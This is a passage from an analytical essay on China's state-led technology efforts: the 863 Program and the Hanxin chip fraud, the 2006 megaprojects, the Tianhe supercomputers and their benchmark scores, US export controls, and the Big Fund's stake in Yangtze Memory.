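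The best evidence gives a lower figure than either. At a press conference in early 2001, the director of the science ministry's general office said that 5.7 billion yuan had gone into the programme over 15 years (CERNET, *High-tech sector to get cash injection*, 2001). This averages 380 million a year. *我国的科技计划体制急需改革* (1999), by Deng Xin'an, an official in the Academy of Sciences' planning and finance bureau, cites a consistent figure of 450 million yuan for civilian 863 spending in 1996, taken from the state's own annual report.

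A budget of 10 billion yuan in 1986 alone is not credible, because it would have given the 863 Program a larger share of the state budget than all of Chinese science received a decade later. According to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2004), all government spending on science came to 34.9 billion yuan in 1996, or 4.4 percent of the state budget. The 10 billion was most likely a ceiling for the full 15 years, and the program seems to have spent a good deal less. The 11 billion might include military work that the ministry left out of its total, but no primary source confirms this.

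The main increase came later. Ma puts central government funding for the civilian side at 15 billion yuan for 2001–05, with more than 24 billion in matching funds from ministries, local governments and grant winners. The central funding averaged 3 billion yuan a year, equal to about 4 percent of government science spending in 2001, up from little more than 1 percent in 1996. The best-known technology programme of the reform era was therefore a minor item in the budget, and the leadership never had to choose between funding it and feeding people, as it had with the atomic bomb.

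### Patents, processors and spacecraft

The ministry had the programme's first 15 years evaluated before it asked for the programme to be renewed. Springut and colleagues date the main evaluation report to 2000 and say it documented successes in catching up with foreign technology. *Program 863* describes a review in 2001 that consulted foreign experts. The State Council renewed the programme in April 2001 and widened its aims. Researchers had been following the leaders in each field. The ministry now wanted them to leap ahead in some fields, create patents that Chinese companies could own, and make major industries more competitive abroad.

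By Ma's count, the civilian side then produced more than 20,000 patent applications, 6,000 granted patents, 70,000 papers and 1,800 technical standards in five years. The number of patents granted was almost three times the total for the previous 15 years. Funding was also roughly three times the total for those 15 years, if the 5.7 billion figure is right.

Some of the products were impressive. The Loongson family of general-purpose processors gave China its first domestically designed 64-bit chip. Two Chinese tunnelling machines that cost half as much as German ones were used on the Shanghai metro. The programme also helped fund the Tianhe-1A supercomputer. Researchers built prototype machines for etching circuits and implanting ions in silicon, and both were in trial use on chip production lines by 2006.

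The programme's part in crewed spaceflight is harder to determine. China Daily's *Programs origin began at symposium in Hebei* traces the idea to a meeting where the rocket engineer Ren Xinmin called for a Chinese space station, and includes the 1986 letter in the same account. Space was one of the seven original fields, and *Program 863* lists the Shenzhou spacecraft among the results. But China had been building rockets since the 1950s, and in 1992 the leadership approved crewed flight as a separate programme. The 863 experts helped to get the project considered, but that doesn't mean the 863 programme built the spacecraft.

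The same problem affects most of the achievements. Panels gave grants to laboratories that were already strong, and nobody published a comparison with similar laboratories that received none. Many projects also had several sponsors. Ma mentions support from the Academy of Sciences, the education ministry and local governments, followed by industrial ministries once a technology was nearly ready to sell. Each sponsor could report the same chip or machine as its own result. Deng Xin'an complained in 1999 that researchers could use one project to satisfy two programmes, and that some projects kept their funding for more than ten years with slight changes of wording.

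Patents are an especially poor measure because the ministry used them to choose and judge projects. Applicants who know this will file more patents, whether or not the technology is good. Commercial use is a stricter test, and the numbers for it are much smaller. The ministry and Zhejiang province held three events to match 863 results with private investors. The events produced 36 deals, five of which had reached production or trial production by the time Ma spoke.

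Vice-minister Ma told the programme's own experts and managers that most of its research only showed that China could now make what others already had, and that very little was truly original. Ma pointed out that Google's search engine and Microsoft Windows had not come out of a government research plan. Ma also thought that researchers who could not risk failure would simply assemble existing technology to satisfy the terms of their grants. The criticism is a little harsh, since the four scientists who proposed the programme had meant it to track foreign technology. Catching up was useful to China in 1986, and it still is in chips. But the programme mostly fell short of its 2001 aim of leaping ahead.

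### The Hanxin fraud

In April 2006, when Ma gave that speech, the science ministry was already investigating Chen Jin over the worst known fraud in the programme. Chen had earned a doctorate in computer engineering at the University of Texas and tested chips for Motorola. In 2000 Chen returned to China and joined Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which accepted a CV that listed invented chip-design experience. Chen soon had an 863 project to develop a digital signal processor, a chip that handles sound, images and radio signals.

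*從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗* (Cao 2008) gives the fullest account, drawing on investigations by Chinese business journalists. In August 2002 Chen bought ten Motorola chips through a brother in the United States. Labourers rubbed off the Motorola name with sandpaper, and a packaging company in Shanghai printed "Hanxin", or "China chip", in its place. Chen then had a music player built around the chip as a demonstration, and collected false certificates that Chinese companies had designed, made, packaged and tested the chip.

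Hanxin-1 was unveiled on 26 February 2003 at a press conference attended by officials from the information ministry and the Shanghai government. The appraisal panel, which included members of the national academies and the head of the 863 Program's group on integrated circuits, declared that the chip met advanced international standards and was a milestone in the history of Chinese chips. Chen's company said it had orders for more than a million. Chen later won over 40 state research projects worth more than 100 million yuan in total. He also applied for 12 patents using the fake chips, which shows that patent counts can include fraudulent work.

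The panel could have caught this easily. Cao points out that testing the chip and comparing it with products already on sale would have revealed the Motorola part, as would asking which factory had made it. Xinhua's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) reports the official finding that Chen had deceived the appraisal teams, but Cao accuses well-known experts of helping with a false appraisal.

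The usual review process made either explanation possible. Deng Xin'an had written years earlier that reviewers were usually the applicant's acquaintances, that applicants sometimes named them directly, and that almost no project failed its final inspection. Cao cites a saying among Chinese scientists that small grants get a big review and big grants get none. Senior scientists also had reason to be lenient, since the person they were reviewing might review them the following year.

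Insiders reported the fraud to more than 40 national and local government bodies, which ignored them. A letter in December 2005 led to an inquiry by two ministries and the Shanghai government, according to The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006). In January an anonymous article set out the details online, and the university called it a fabrication and threatened legal action. The inquiry covered four generations of Hanxin chips and found that they did not perform as Chen had claimed. One design that was supposed to have two processing cores had only one.

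On 12 May 2006 the university dismissed Chen. The science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission stopped funding the work, and the education ministry took back a prestigious title. South China Morning Post's *Mainland chip exposed as a fake* reports that the government also banned Chen from state research and demanded its money back. The government recovered some of it. Nearly two years later, Cao noted that prosecutors had brought no charges. By contrast, when the South Korean biologist Hwang Woo-suk faked stem-cell results at about the same time, Seoul National University published its findings within eleven days, and Hwang went on trial.

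Hanxin is better evidence of weak checks than of widespread false research in the 863 program, since it was one fraud among thousands of grants. The fake was crude, and the people who might have stopped it included some of the country's leading chip specialists, but a panel could still certify the chip after seeing a working music player.

Springut and colleagues describe a more ordinary failure in the programme, in which ARCA Technology took 15 million yuan to develop a processor, never delivered the one it had promised, overpaid its staff and speculated in property. In 2004 Ma told a newspaper that officials interfered in academic decisions, that project selection was unfair and that fraud was common. The ministry therefore knew about these problems before the Hanxin scandal broke, but that had not led anyone to test the chip.

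### The sixteen megaprojects of 2006

While investigators were looking into Hanxin, the State Council published a science and technology plan running to 2020. More than 2,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists had spent two years on it, and it openly called for a return to the whole-of-nation system. Its main new feature was a set of 16 megaprojects, each with a named product or problem. The government kept three of them secret. The other thirteen were:

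- **Electronics:** core electronic components, including high-end chips and basic software; the manufacture of very large integrated circuits; and the next generation of wireless broadband.
- **Machines and aircraft:** advanced machine tools, and a large passenger aircraft.
- **Energy:** advanced nuclear reactors, and large oil and gas fields.
- **Space:** crewed flight and lunar exploration, and high-resolution observation of the Earth.
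- **Health, farming and water:** new drugs, the control of AIDS, hepatitis and other major diseases, genetically modified organisms, and the treatment of polluted water.

Naming targets like these, whose success could be judged by whether an airliner flew, for example, brought policy closer to the bomb programme than the 863 Program had been. Still, 16 is a large number of top priorities, and the same plan also listed 68 priority themes. Springut and colleagues attribute the unwieldy list to drafting by committee. Ministries and scientists had put forward their own fields, and leaving one out would have made enemies.

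The management also differed from that of the 1960s. An interagency leading group chose the goals, and an office in the science ministry was supposed to coordinate the work. The industry ministry ran the information technology projects, while the planning commission and the finance ministry helped decide funding. Zhou Enlai's committee had represented much the same interests, but Zhou could order a minister to release a factory. The megaproject managers mostly offered money and expected companies, banks and local governments to add their own.

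In May 2009 the State Council decided to spend 32.8 billion yuan that year on 11 of the megaprojects, and another 30 billion in 2010. The 2009 sum was more than twice what the central government had given the civilian 863 Program in all of 2001–05. The haste was partly a response to the financial crisis. The 2008 stimulus package set aside 27 billion yuan to speed up the chip, electronics and wireless projects, so they became a way to support the economy as well as develop technology.

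Larger grants made the choice of recipients more important. The biologists Yigong Shi and Yi Rao wrote in a 2010 *Science* article, quoted by Springut and colleagues, that the annual guidelines for the biggest grants were often so narrow that the intended winners were obvious. Committees appointed by officials wrote the guidelines, and scientists learned that knowing the right people mattered more than doing good research. Both men worked at leading Beijing universities and had something to lose by saying this publicly.

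Narrow guidelines can have an innocent explanation. *国家高技术研究发展计划（863计划）2015年度项目申报指南*, the 863 Program's call for proposals for 2015, requested the design of a much faster supercomputer, set a minimum energy efficiency, and suggested that the leading builders apply together. Only a few groups in China could build such a machine, so a fully open contest would have been largely a formality. Concentrating resources also requires the state to favour some applicants. But from outside, a sensible choice looks much like a favour to a friend, and the reviewers who might have told them apart were the same ones who had missed the Hanxin fraud.

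Springut and colleagues concluded in January 2011 that the government had helped Chinese makers of telephone equipment grow but had so far failed to encourage notable innovation in semiconductors. This was an early judgment, made less than two years after large-scale funding began, and a new manufacturing process or machine can take a decade to develop. The manufacturing project could at least build on the etching and implanting machines of the 863 years. But grants had not given China a competitive chip industry by 2014, when the leadership turned to buying shares in chip firms through the Big Fund.

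The telephone-equipment makers, by contrast, already had products and customers. Ma had complained in 2006 that the 863 Program often could not find a suitable company to lead a project. A grant can help a strong company take on something difficult, but it does much less where no strong company exists. In this respect, an AI effort would start from a better position than the chip megaprojects did.

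Some Chinese economists had opposed the whole approach because they thought the country had done very well by buying proven technology abroad, and that large research programmes of its own were a waste. Some scientists disliked the plan because they thought directing research from above would produce more copies and few discoveries. The economists' case looked strong while foreign companies were willing to sell, but it became much weaker for advanced chips once Washington began to restrict sales. The state then had reason to value even an inferior Chinese machine.

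### The end of the programme, 2014–2016

By the 2010s the 863 Program was one of many overlapping sources of research money. Deng Xin'an had counted 20 national science programmes in 1999, besides those run by ministries, provinces and the Academy. Each had its own forms, inspections and review meetings. Researchers spent their time reporting to several offices about the same work, and money arrived late because it passed through so many offices. When an official in charge moved on, even the project's leader might struggle to explain which sponsor was paying for what.

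This fragmentation also made misuse easier. Chen Jin had received money from several ministries. None of them tracked how it was spent, and each could rely on the others' approval as reassurance. Research misconduct extended well beyond chips. Springut and colleagues cite a Chinese government study in which a third of 6,000 scientists at six leading institutions admitted to plagiarism or inventing data.

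The government began to reform its research funding system in 2014. JST Asia and Pacific Research Center's *China's Science and Technology Innovation Policies* describes the aim as reducing inefficiency and fragmentation. From 2015 officials merged national programmes and tied evaluation more closely to results. In 2016 the 863 Program and its counterpart for basic research, the 973 Program, became part of a new National Key R&D Program. The megaprojects continued separately until 2020.

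The merger addressed the duplication, since the managers of a single programme can at least see when they are paying twice for the same work. It did less about the reviewers, who still came from the same small community of specialists. In 1999 an official inside the system had described the duplication, the friendly review panels and the inspections that nobody failed, but the reform began only fifteen years later.

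## The Tianhe supercomputers, 2009 to now

### A military university and its city customers

The National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, built China's first supercomputer in 1983. In October 2009 it unveiled Tianhe-1, an 863 project begun in 2008. An enlarged version, Tianhe-1A, went into service in Tianjin in October 2010. In November it took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful computers. Japan's K computer overtook it in June 2011. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, led the ranking from June 2013 until June 2016.

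The university designed and assembled these machines, and the host cities helped run them. The national supercomputing centre in Tianjin answers to a council that includes the university, departments of the city's economic development zone and the committee that governs the city's Binhai New Area.

Guangzhou acted more like a customer. *Guangzhou to Spend 2.4 Billion RMB on the World's Fastest Computer* (Tan and Liu, 2012) quotes the mayor, Chen Jianhua, telling a city conference in March 2012 that the city wanted the world's fastest computer and that he would go to Changsha that weekend to order it. The city called the computing centre its number one project in science and technology. By May it had signed a development contract with the military university and chosen a site on a campus of Sun Yat-sen University (Shi, 2012, *'Tian He II' will be Located in the East Campus*). According to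 Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center*, the province, the city and the two universities founded the centre with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology.

Newspapers later put the cost of Tianhe-2 at 2.4 or 2.5 billion yuan, roughly $390 million. The city's announced budget would have covered nearly all of that, although the province or the ministry may have reimbursed the city for some of it. The central government did not need a body like Zhou Enlai's committee to force the project through, because it had a capable contractor in the army and a mayor who could gain a world record for his city by paying for the machine.

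### Foreign chips in a Chinese frame

American chips did most of the calculating in Tianhe-1A. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, told SIAM News that Intel made the main processors and Nvidia made the graphics chips that sped them up. A small number of Chinese processors worked at the front end, where users log in and submit jobs. Dongarra was most interested in the Chinese interconnect, the network that carries data between the processors. The military university had designed its switches and routers, which were twice as fast as the commercial equipment in many other supercomputers. In a 2017 newspaper interview, Liu Guangming, the director of the Tianjin centre, also listed the university's own operating system, Kylin, among the machine's Chinese innovations.

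Tianhe-2 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Each of its 16,000 nodes, or separate computing units, held two Intel processors and three Intel accelerators (chips that do large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel), for a total of 80,000 Intel chips. The interconnect was again Chinese, as were some of the auxiliary processors.

Getting 80,000 chips to work on a single problem is difficult, and buying the chips does not provide the skill to do it. Still, the project depended on a foreign company, Intel, that was happy to sell them. Intel publicized the result in *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org*, and expected the machine to help with weather forecasting, energy and medicine.

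### What first place measured

Engineers measure supercomputers in petaflops, where one petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second. Three figures describe Tianhe-2, and they differ enormously.

Tianhe-2's theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy, was 54.9 petaflops. The military university supplied that figure, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Builds World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2013) repeats it.

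The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves one huge set of linear equations with nearly all nonzero coefficients. Solving n equations takes about n³ operations on about n² stored numbers, so the computer can use each number many times after fetching it from memory, and its arithmetic units seldom have to wait for data. Tianhe-2 scored 33.86 petaflops, or 62 percent of its peak of 54.9 petaflops.

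A newer test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), also solves a large set of equations, but each equation has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, however large the set is. The computer does little arithmetic with each number before it has to fetch another, so memory and network speed matter far more than in Linpack. Simulations of weather or airflow often work this way. Tianhe-2 scored 0.580 petaflops on HPCG, 1.7 percent of its Linpack score and 1.1 percent of its peak.

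Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek (2016), in *HPCG Update*, list the HPCG results for June 2016, and Dongarra, in *International HPC Activities*, gives the Linpack shares for the same month:

| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | Share of peak | HPCG (petaflops) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2, China | 33.9 | 62% | 0.580 | 1.1% |
| K computer, Japan | 10.5 | 93% | 0.554 | 4.9% |
| Titan, United States | 17.6 | 65% | 0.322 | 1.2% |
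| Sunway TaihuLight, China | 93.0 | 74% | 0.371 | 0.3% |

Scores near 1 percent were not unique to Chinese machines, since Titan did about as badly. Tianhe-2 had the highest HPCG score in the world, but it was only about 5 percent faster than Japan's older K computer on that benchmark, while on Linpack it was more than three times as fast. A scientist whose program resembled HPCG would have gained very little by moving from the K computer to Tianhe-2, which had led the world ranking for three years.

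In a 2016 talk, Dongarra and colleagues criticized Linpack, the test behind the ranking. They said that its scores no longer closely tracked the performance of real programs, that it encouraged poor design choices, and that people used it for marketing and bought machines based on one number. Guangzhou's order for the world's fastest computer is a fair example of such a purchase.

### Who used the machines

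Neither test measures how many people use a computer or what they get from it. Doubts about the machines' usefulness began with Tianhe-1A. Michigan Public (2011) reported that, according to Chinese computer scientists, only about 10 percent of the government's investment in the field went to software. Dongarra thought it was too early to call the machine a white elephant, but compared it to a racing car that still needed everything else around it.

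Physicists at the Daya Bay nuclear plant, an hour or two from Guangzhou, seemed likely users of Tianhe-2 because their detector produced huge amounts of data almost every day. Chen's *World's fastest computer, Tianhe-2, might get very little use* reports that Cao Jun, a team leader there, had no interest in it. Cao expected the data to overwhelm the machine and thought a slower computer at the Academy of Sciences could do the work faster and more cheaply.

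The best-known figures come from June 2014, when potential users met Guangzhou's deputy mayor. By then Tianhe-2 had served 120 clients and was running at 34 percent of capacity, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's world-beating supercomputer fails to impress some potential clients*. Electricity cost 400,000 to 600,000 yuan a day, which users ultimately had to pay. A year's electricity would cost 6 to 9 percent of what the machine had cost to build. Clients also had to write their own programs, and Chi Xuebin, a deputy director at the Academy's computing centre, said this would take some of them years or even a decade.

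If every program had run at the HPCG rate and the machine had been busy 34 percent of the time, its average output would have been about 0.2 petaflops, or less than half a percent of peak. Some real programs run much faster than HPCG, so this figure is only illustrative. The 34 percent is also a poor guide to the machine's use over its lifetime, because trial operations had started only that April.

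Responding to the criticism of Tianhe-2, Yuan Xuefeng, the centre's director, conceded that the bills might be large at first, but said that the machine could save years of experiments and that the centre would train young programmers. *China's Supercomputing Strategy Called Out* (Trader, 2014) summarizes a fuller reply from Lu Yutong, the machine's chief designer. Lu pointed to work on energy, weather, aircraft and medicine, and to earthquake software running on Tianhe-2 that was in contention for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing.

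Lu also said that Tianhe-2 nearly matched the American machines Titan and Sequoia in energy use. By Dongarra's figures, that is true of energy per calculation, but Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts in total, while each of the American machines drew about 8. Lu conceded that China was still behind in software and said that good programs depended on the country's general scientific level.

Trader also relays a Chinese news report that a separate Tianhe-1, in Changsha, had stood unused since 2013 in a leaking, mouldy room while Hunan University and the provincial government argued about its transfer. An official promised to settle the matter by August. The dispute arose because the province had commissioned an expensive computer without first making sure that someone would take charge of it, not because of any technical difficulty.

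Use seems to have improved later, though the evidence covers only particular applications and includes no newer utilization rate. TOP500 (2015) reported that outsiders still found it hard to tell what Tianhe-2 was being used for, but that it had begun to speed up genome analysis. Asian Scientist's *The Next Supercomputing Superpower* (2017) described past criticism of it as a "stunt machine" with impressive specifications and too little software.

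China's next record holder, Sunway TaihuLight, came from a different state research centre, and its users had more help from the start. Dongarra counted 35 applications on it in 2016, six of which ran across the whole machine, and Chinese teams using it produced three of that year's six Gordon Bell finalists. The centre had 20 people to help adapt programs, which could be a large job. Ten people rewrote one code for the new processor, expanding it from 20,000 lines to 100,000.

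### The refusal of 2015

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel technology from reaching the military university and the supercomputing centres in Guangzhou, Tianjin and Changsha. The department cited concern that these institutions were using computers with Intel parts for nuclear research. This was one of the first American export controls aimed at Chinese supercomputing centres, and it came while the university was planning to enlarge Tianhe-2.

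The university replaced Intel's accelerator with one of its own, the Matrix-2000. Lu, by then director of the Guangzhou centre, presented the plan at a conference in Germany that summer, only about five months after the refusal, so the engineers had probably been working on the chip already. They hoped to install it by 2016, but Dongarra reported in September 2017 that the upgrade was only a quarter complete (quoted in HPCwire, 2017). He was still impressed that the university had produced the chip and its software in only about two years.

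The chip's peak speed follows from its design. It has 128 cores, or small processors, and each performs 16 calculations per clock cycle at 1.2 billion cycles a second:

128 × 16 × 1.2 billion = about 2.46 trillion calculations a second

The Matrix-2000 was roughly twice as fast as the Intel accelerators in Tianhe-2. Dongarra judged it to be about level with Intel's newest accelerator, which seems generous, because another of his presentations gives the Intel part a peak of up to 3.46 trillion operations per second. The university said a Chinese factory had made the chip but would not disclose the manufacturing process.

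The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, was only partly Chinese. In 2016 Dongarra had expected it to combine the new accelerator with Chinese main processors, but the finished design kept Intel main processors, 35,584 in all. Tianhe-2A entered the ranking in 2018 with a Linpack score of 61.4 petaflops out of a peak of 100.7, according to TOP500. The score was nearly double the old one and placed the machine fourth in 2019.

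The refusal also strengthened the case for Chinese parts across the field. Dongarra described the new attitude as "anything but from the US", and noted that the government's five-year plan ruled out American chips for the next generation of machines. But the move to Chinese processors had started earlier. TaihuLight's processor received money from one of the 16 megaprojects of 2006, the one for high-end chips and basic software, and the machine took first place in June 2016 without any American processors. This was a clearer success than anything the megaproject had produced by 2011. However, the processor could not fetch data fast enough to keep up with its calculations. It could perform about 22 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with about 7 for Intel's accelerators, which helps explain why TaihuLight reached only 0.3 percent of its peak on HPCG.

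In April 2021 the US Commerce Department added seven Chinese organizations to its Entity List of foreign buyers subject to export controls. They included the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, the Shanghai design centre behind TaihuLight's processor, and Phytium, the Tianjin company that develops the Chinese processors used in the Tianhe machines. The department said that the seven had helped to build supercomputers for the Chinese military or for weapons programmes. Phytium designs chips but relies on other companies to make them, so the listing threatened its access to foreign factories as well as to American parts.

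### The machines outside the ranking

The next target was exascale, a speed of 1,000 petaflops or more. China funded three competing prototypes, one each from the Tianhe team, the Sunway team and Sugon, a computer maker with roots in the Academy of Sciences. Officials at the Tianjin centre promised that an entirely Chinese Tianhe-3 would be fully operational by 2020, ahead of the American exascale machine (*Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing*, 2018).

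The public announcements then stopped. *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* (2019) mentions reports that Sugon had planned to show a world-class machine at a conference and then held it back. Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, and China did not submit results for Tianhe-3 or the new Sunway. A plausible reason is fear of more American restrictions, because the United States had already placed the builders of China's earlier record holders under export controls.

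Scientific papers show that both machines exist. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) used them and two other supercomputers to simulate how the steel of a nuclear reactor vessel ages. It gives Tianhe-3 more than 110,000 nodes and a theoretical peak of 1.6 exaflops, and the new Sunway a peak of 1.5 exaflops. The Tianhe figures are only roughly consistent, since 110,000 nodes at the stated speed of 11.5 teraflops each would make about 1.3 exaflops.

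Tianhe-3's real speed is harder to determine because nobody outside the project can check it. According to *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to the new Tianhe design, a small prototype reached 80 percent of its peak on Linpack. If the full machine matched that efficiency, it would score nearly 1.3 exaflops and rank fourth in the world today, but efficiency often falls as a machine grows.

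The missing submissions have made the TOP500 a poor guide to Chinese computing. In June 2016 China owned about a third of the 500 listed systems. By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Newer machines had pushed Tianhe-2A down to 31st place by June 2025.

### LineShine and the return to first place

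In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, entered the TOP500 ranking in first place. It is housed in the Shenzhen centre that the United States had listed in 2021. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports a Linpack score of 2.198 exaflops, or 80 percent of peak, compared with 1.809 for the American El Capitan in second place. LineShine's processors, interconnect and operating system are all Chinese. It was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other large system.

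LineShine is not a Tianhe machine, but it draws on the same experience. Its operating system is called Kylin, like that of Tianhe-1A, and its chief designer is Lu Yutong, who now works at Sun Yat-sen University, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). China thus retained the skills that went into Tianhe-2 despite the embargo and Lu's change of employer. LineShine also ranks first on HPCG, with 22 petaflops. That is only 0.8 percent of its peak, but El Capitan's HPCG score is about 1 percent of its Linpack score, so a low ratio no longer sets the Chinese machine apart.

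Linpack requires very precise arithmetic, while AI programs mostly use shorter, less precise numbers that specialized chips can process much faster. LineShine has no such chips. On a test that allows the shorter numbers, it reaches 7.92 exaflops and ranks fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might be better evidence of Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its position in AI.

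The hardware and the software developed at very different speeds. While American chips were for sale, Guangzhou went from the mayor's announcement to first place in the world in fifteen months. After the refusal, the university took about three years to replace one of the two main kinds of Intel chip, and it took eleven years for a machine with only Chinese processors to lead both tests. Software was harder to speed up with money. A mayor could order a computer from one contractor, but the programs had to come from hundreds of research groups, and each had to decide whether years of rewriting were worthwhile.

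## The Big Fund's design and results, 2014 to now

### Why the state began buying shares

Guangzhou could buy the chips for Tianhe-2 from Intel, but making advanced chips in China takes factories that cost billions of dollars and can lose money for years. Grants of a few million yuan from the 863 Program were far too small for that. The memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) started in 2016 with roughly 39 billion yuan from its founding shareholders.

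In 2014 the State Council issued a guideline that, according to Tiffert (2023), opened the current phase of chip policy. It combined targets and tax relief with equity capital, which state-linked funds would invest in chip companies. The industry ministry announced the Big Fund on 14 October (Global Trade Alert).

A grant is gone once the recipient has spent it, but a shareholder has a claim on future profits and can sell the stake and reinvest the money. A shareholder can also demand to see the accounts, and none of Chen Jin's sponsors had tracked where the Hanxin money went. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) argue in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that officials usually know too little to pick good companies, so they hand the choice to professional fund managers. They also argue that private investors who buy in alongside the state have a reason to examine the company too, because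 they share any losses with the state.

Local governments had a further motive to buy shares in companies instead of subsidizing them. An amendment to the Budget Law in August 2014 restricted their borrowing, and a State Council notice that December stopped them from setting their own subsidy rates, but their officials still needed economic growth to win promotion. In 2015 Wuhan, where YMTC would open, announced that its industrial development money should go into shares rather than subsidies. The central government set up the Big Fund before the amendment took effect, so the amendment cannot explain the fund itself, but it helps explain why so many cities copied the method. By 2023 China had more than 1,800 government guidance funds, with a combined fundraising goal of $1.52 trillion.

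### Who pays and who chooses

The Big Fund is a company with shareholders. According to a 2022 TechNode opinion piece by the chip consultant Stewart Randall, the Finance Ministry held more than a quarter of the equity, and the other main investors were central government institutions and large state-owned firms. Phase one began with 98.7 billion yuan in 2014 and raised 138.7 billion in all.

Phase two followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan. Saleem's *China Launches a $29 Billion Fund to Fight U.S. Semiconductor Dominance* reported that the Finance Ministry contributed 22.5 billion, or about 11 percent. More state firms and local investors supplied the rest. One was a fund financed mainly by the state investors of Anhui, the home province of the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT. The central government had thus doubled its chip money partly by bringing in partners that had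 their own local companies to support.

A separate company, Sino IC Capital, manages the investments. Its chief executive and the head of the fund both came under corruption investigation in 2022, according to Fortune (2024). Venture capital managers typically take a fee of 2 percent a year and a fifth of the profits, which rewards them for choosing companies that succeed. Cheng and colleagues find that Chinese government funds in general prefer manufacturers and older companies with a lot of registered capital. The Big Fund fits that pattern, with about 67 percent of phase one going to manufacturing and 17 percent to design.

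TechNode gives a more detailed breakdown, though its sums cover only part of phase one and stop in mid-2022 for phase two:

| Billions of yuan | Phase one | Phase two, to mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) | 30 | 55 |
| Memory | 19 | no separate figure |
| Chip design | 20 | 18 |
| Packaging and testing | 10 | 13 |
| Equipment | 2 | 0.5 |

Phase two was supposed to make larger investments in fewer companies, especially in design and materials, but it mostly kept funding foundries. Its managers also bought stakes in the suppliers and customers of favoured companies, usually while a local government was opening an industrial park for them.

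When phase three began, Caixin Global (2024) noted that the fund's investors want a return, while many chipmakers struggle to make a profit. This probably steered money toward established chip factories and away from toolmakers that might not sell their first machine within the ten years a manager has to show results.

TechNode estimates that phase one of the fund drew up to 500 billion yuan of private capital into chips between 2015 and 2019, and that phase two might draw 600 billion. Some of that money would have gone into chips anyway, so the estimate is an upper limit on the private investment the fund added. Cities also set up their own chip funds. Beijing's has 8.5 billion yuan of registered capital, according to Shen in the South China Morning Post, and Shenzhen's has 5 billion (Global Times' *Shenzhen establishes 5b yuan fund to boost semiconductor industry development* (2025)). Randall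 describes local investment decisions made in rooms full of politicians, with one or two industry experts whom the others may not hear. Several projects that cities backed in this way collapsed.

### Yangtze Memory from founding to flotation

YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data in phones and storage drives when the power is off. It grew out of Wuhan Xinxin, a chip plant into which Hubei province and its capital, Wuhan, put more than 10 billion yuan in 2006. The plant made flash memory for the American firm Spansion and in 2014 formed its own team to develop 3D NAND, which stacks memory cells in layers to fit more of them on a chip (巨嘴鸟大王, *长江存储冲刺IPO*, 2026). YMTC took over the plant and the team in July 2016. Local governments and a foreign customer, not the Big Fund, had paid for all of this.

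Unigroup, a chip group that came out of Tsinghua University, was the largest founding shareholder, investing 19.7 billion yuan for 51 percent. The Big Fund took 24.1 percent, and two investors owned by Hubei and Wuhan took 13 and 12 percent. If every founder paid the same price per share, the Big Fund's stake cost about 9.3 billion yuan. TechNode puts phase one's total investment in YMTC at 13.5 to 19 billion, so the fund presumably added money later or held part of its stake through other companies.

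Most of this money paid for factories and machines. YMTC recorded about 51 billion yuan in depreciation and amortization between 2023 and March 2026, more than three times the 16 billion it spent on research. Its own engineers developed its chip design, Xtacking, in which the memory cells and control circuits are made on separate silicon wafers and then bonded together. YMTC began mass production of chips with 128 layers in 2021 and 232 layers in 2022. 华尔街见闻's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026) counts it among the first companies to pass 200 layers.

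YMTC's equipment supply was a weak point. In late 2022 the United States restricted sales of the equipment used to make advanced flash memory and put YMTC on its Entity List, which disrupted the company's expansion, according to Caixin Global (2026). Memory prices fell at the same time. In 2023 YMTC lost more than 19 billion yuan, including 11 billion in write-downs on chips it had already made.

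Phase two of the Big Fund bought in that same year, when a private investor might have given up, and the five largest state banks followed in 2024 with 0.61 percent each (Qianlong's *长存控股来了！金融机构股东图谱浮现* (2026)). This may have been the state's most useful contribution, because provincial money could start a flash company, but keeping one open through an embargo and a price collapse took owners who did not need their money back soon.

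Sixteen state investors now own about 97 percent of YMTC's parent company. A Hubei company has 26.5 percent and a Wuhan investment company has 25.4 percent. The two phases of the Big Fund directly hold 12.0 and 11.4 percent, and phase one also has a stake in the Wuhan investment company. Employees hold 1.3 percent, and a fund owned almost entirely by a maker of walnut drinks has 1 percent. The prospectus lists no controlling shareholder, and the central fund would need support from Hubei or Wuhan to win a vote.

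In August 2026 the parent company applied to raise 33 billion yuan on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies, at a valuation of up to 330 billion yuan. At that valuation, phase one's direct stake would be worth about 36 billion yuan after the sale of new shares, roughly two to two and a half times TechNode's estimate of phase one's investment. That is a decent return over ten years, but few private funds would have accepted the risk for it.

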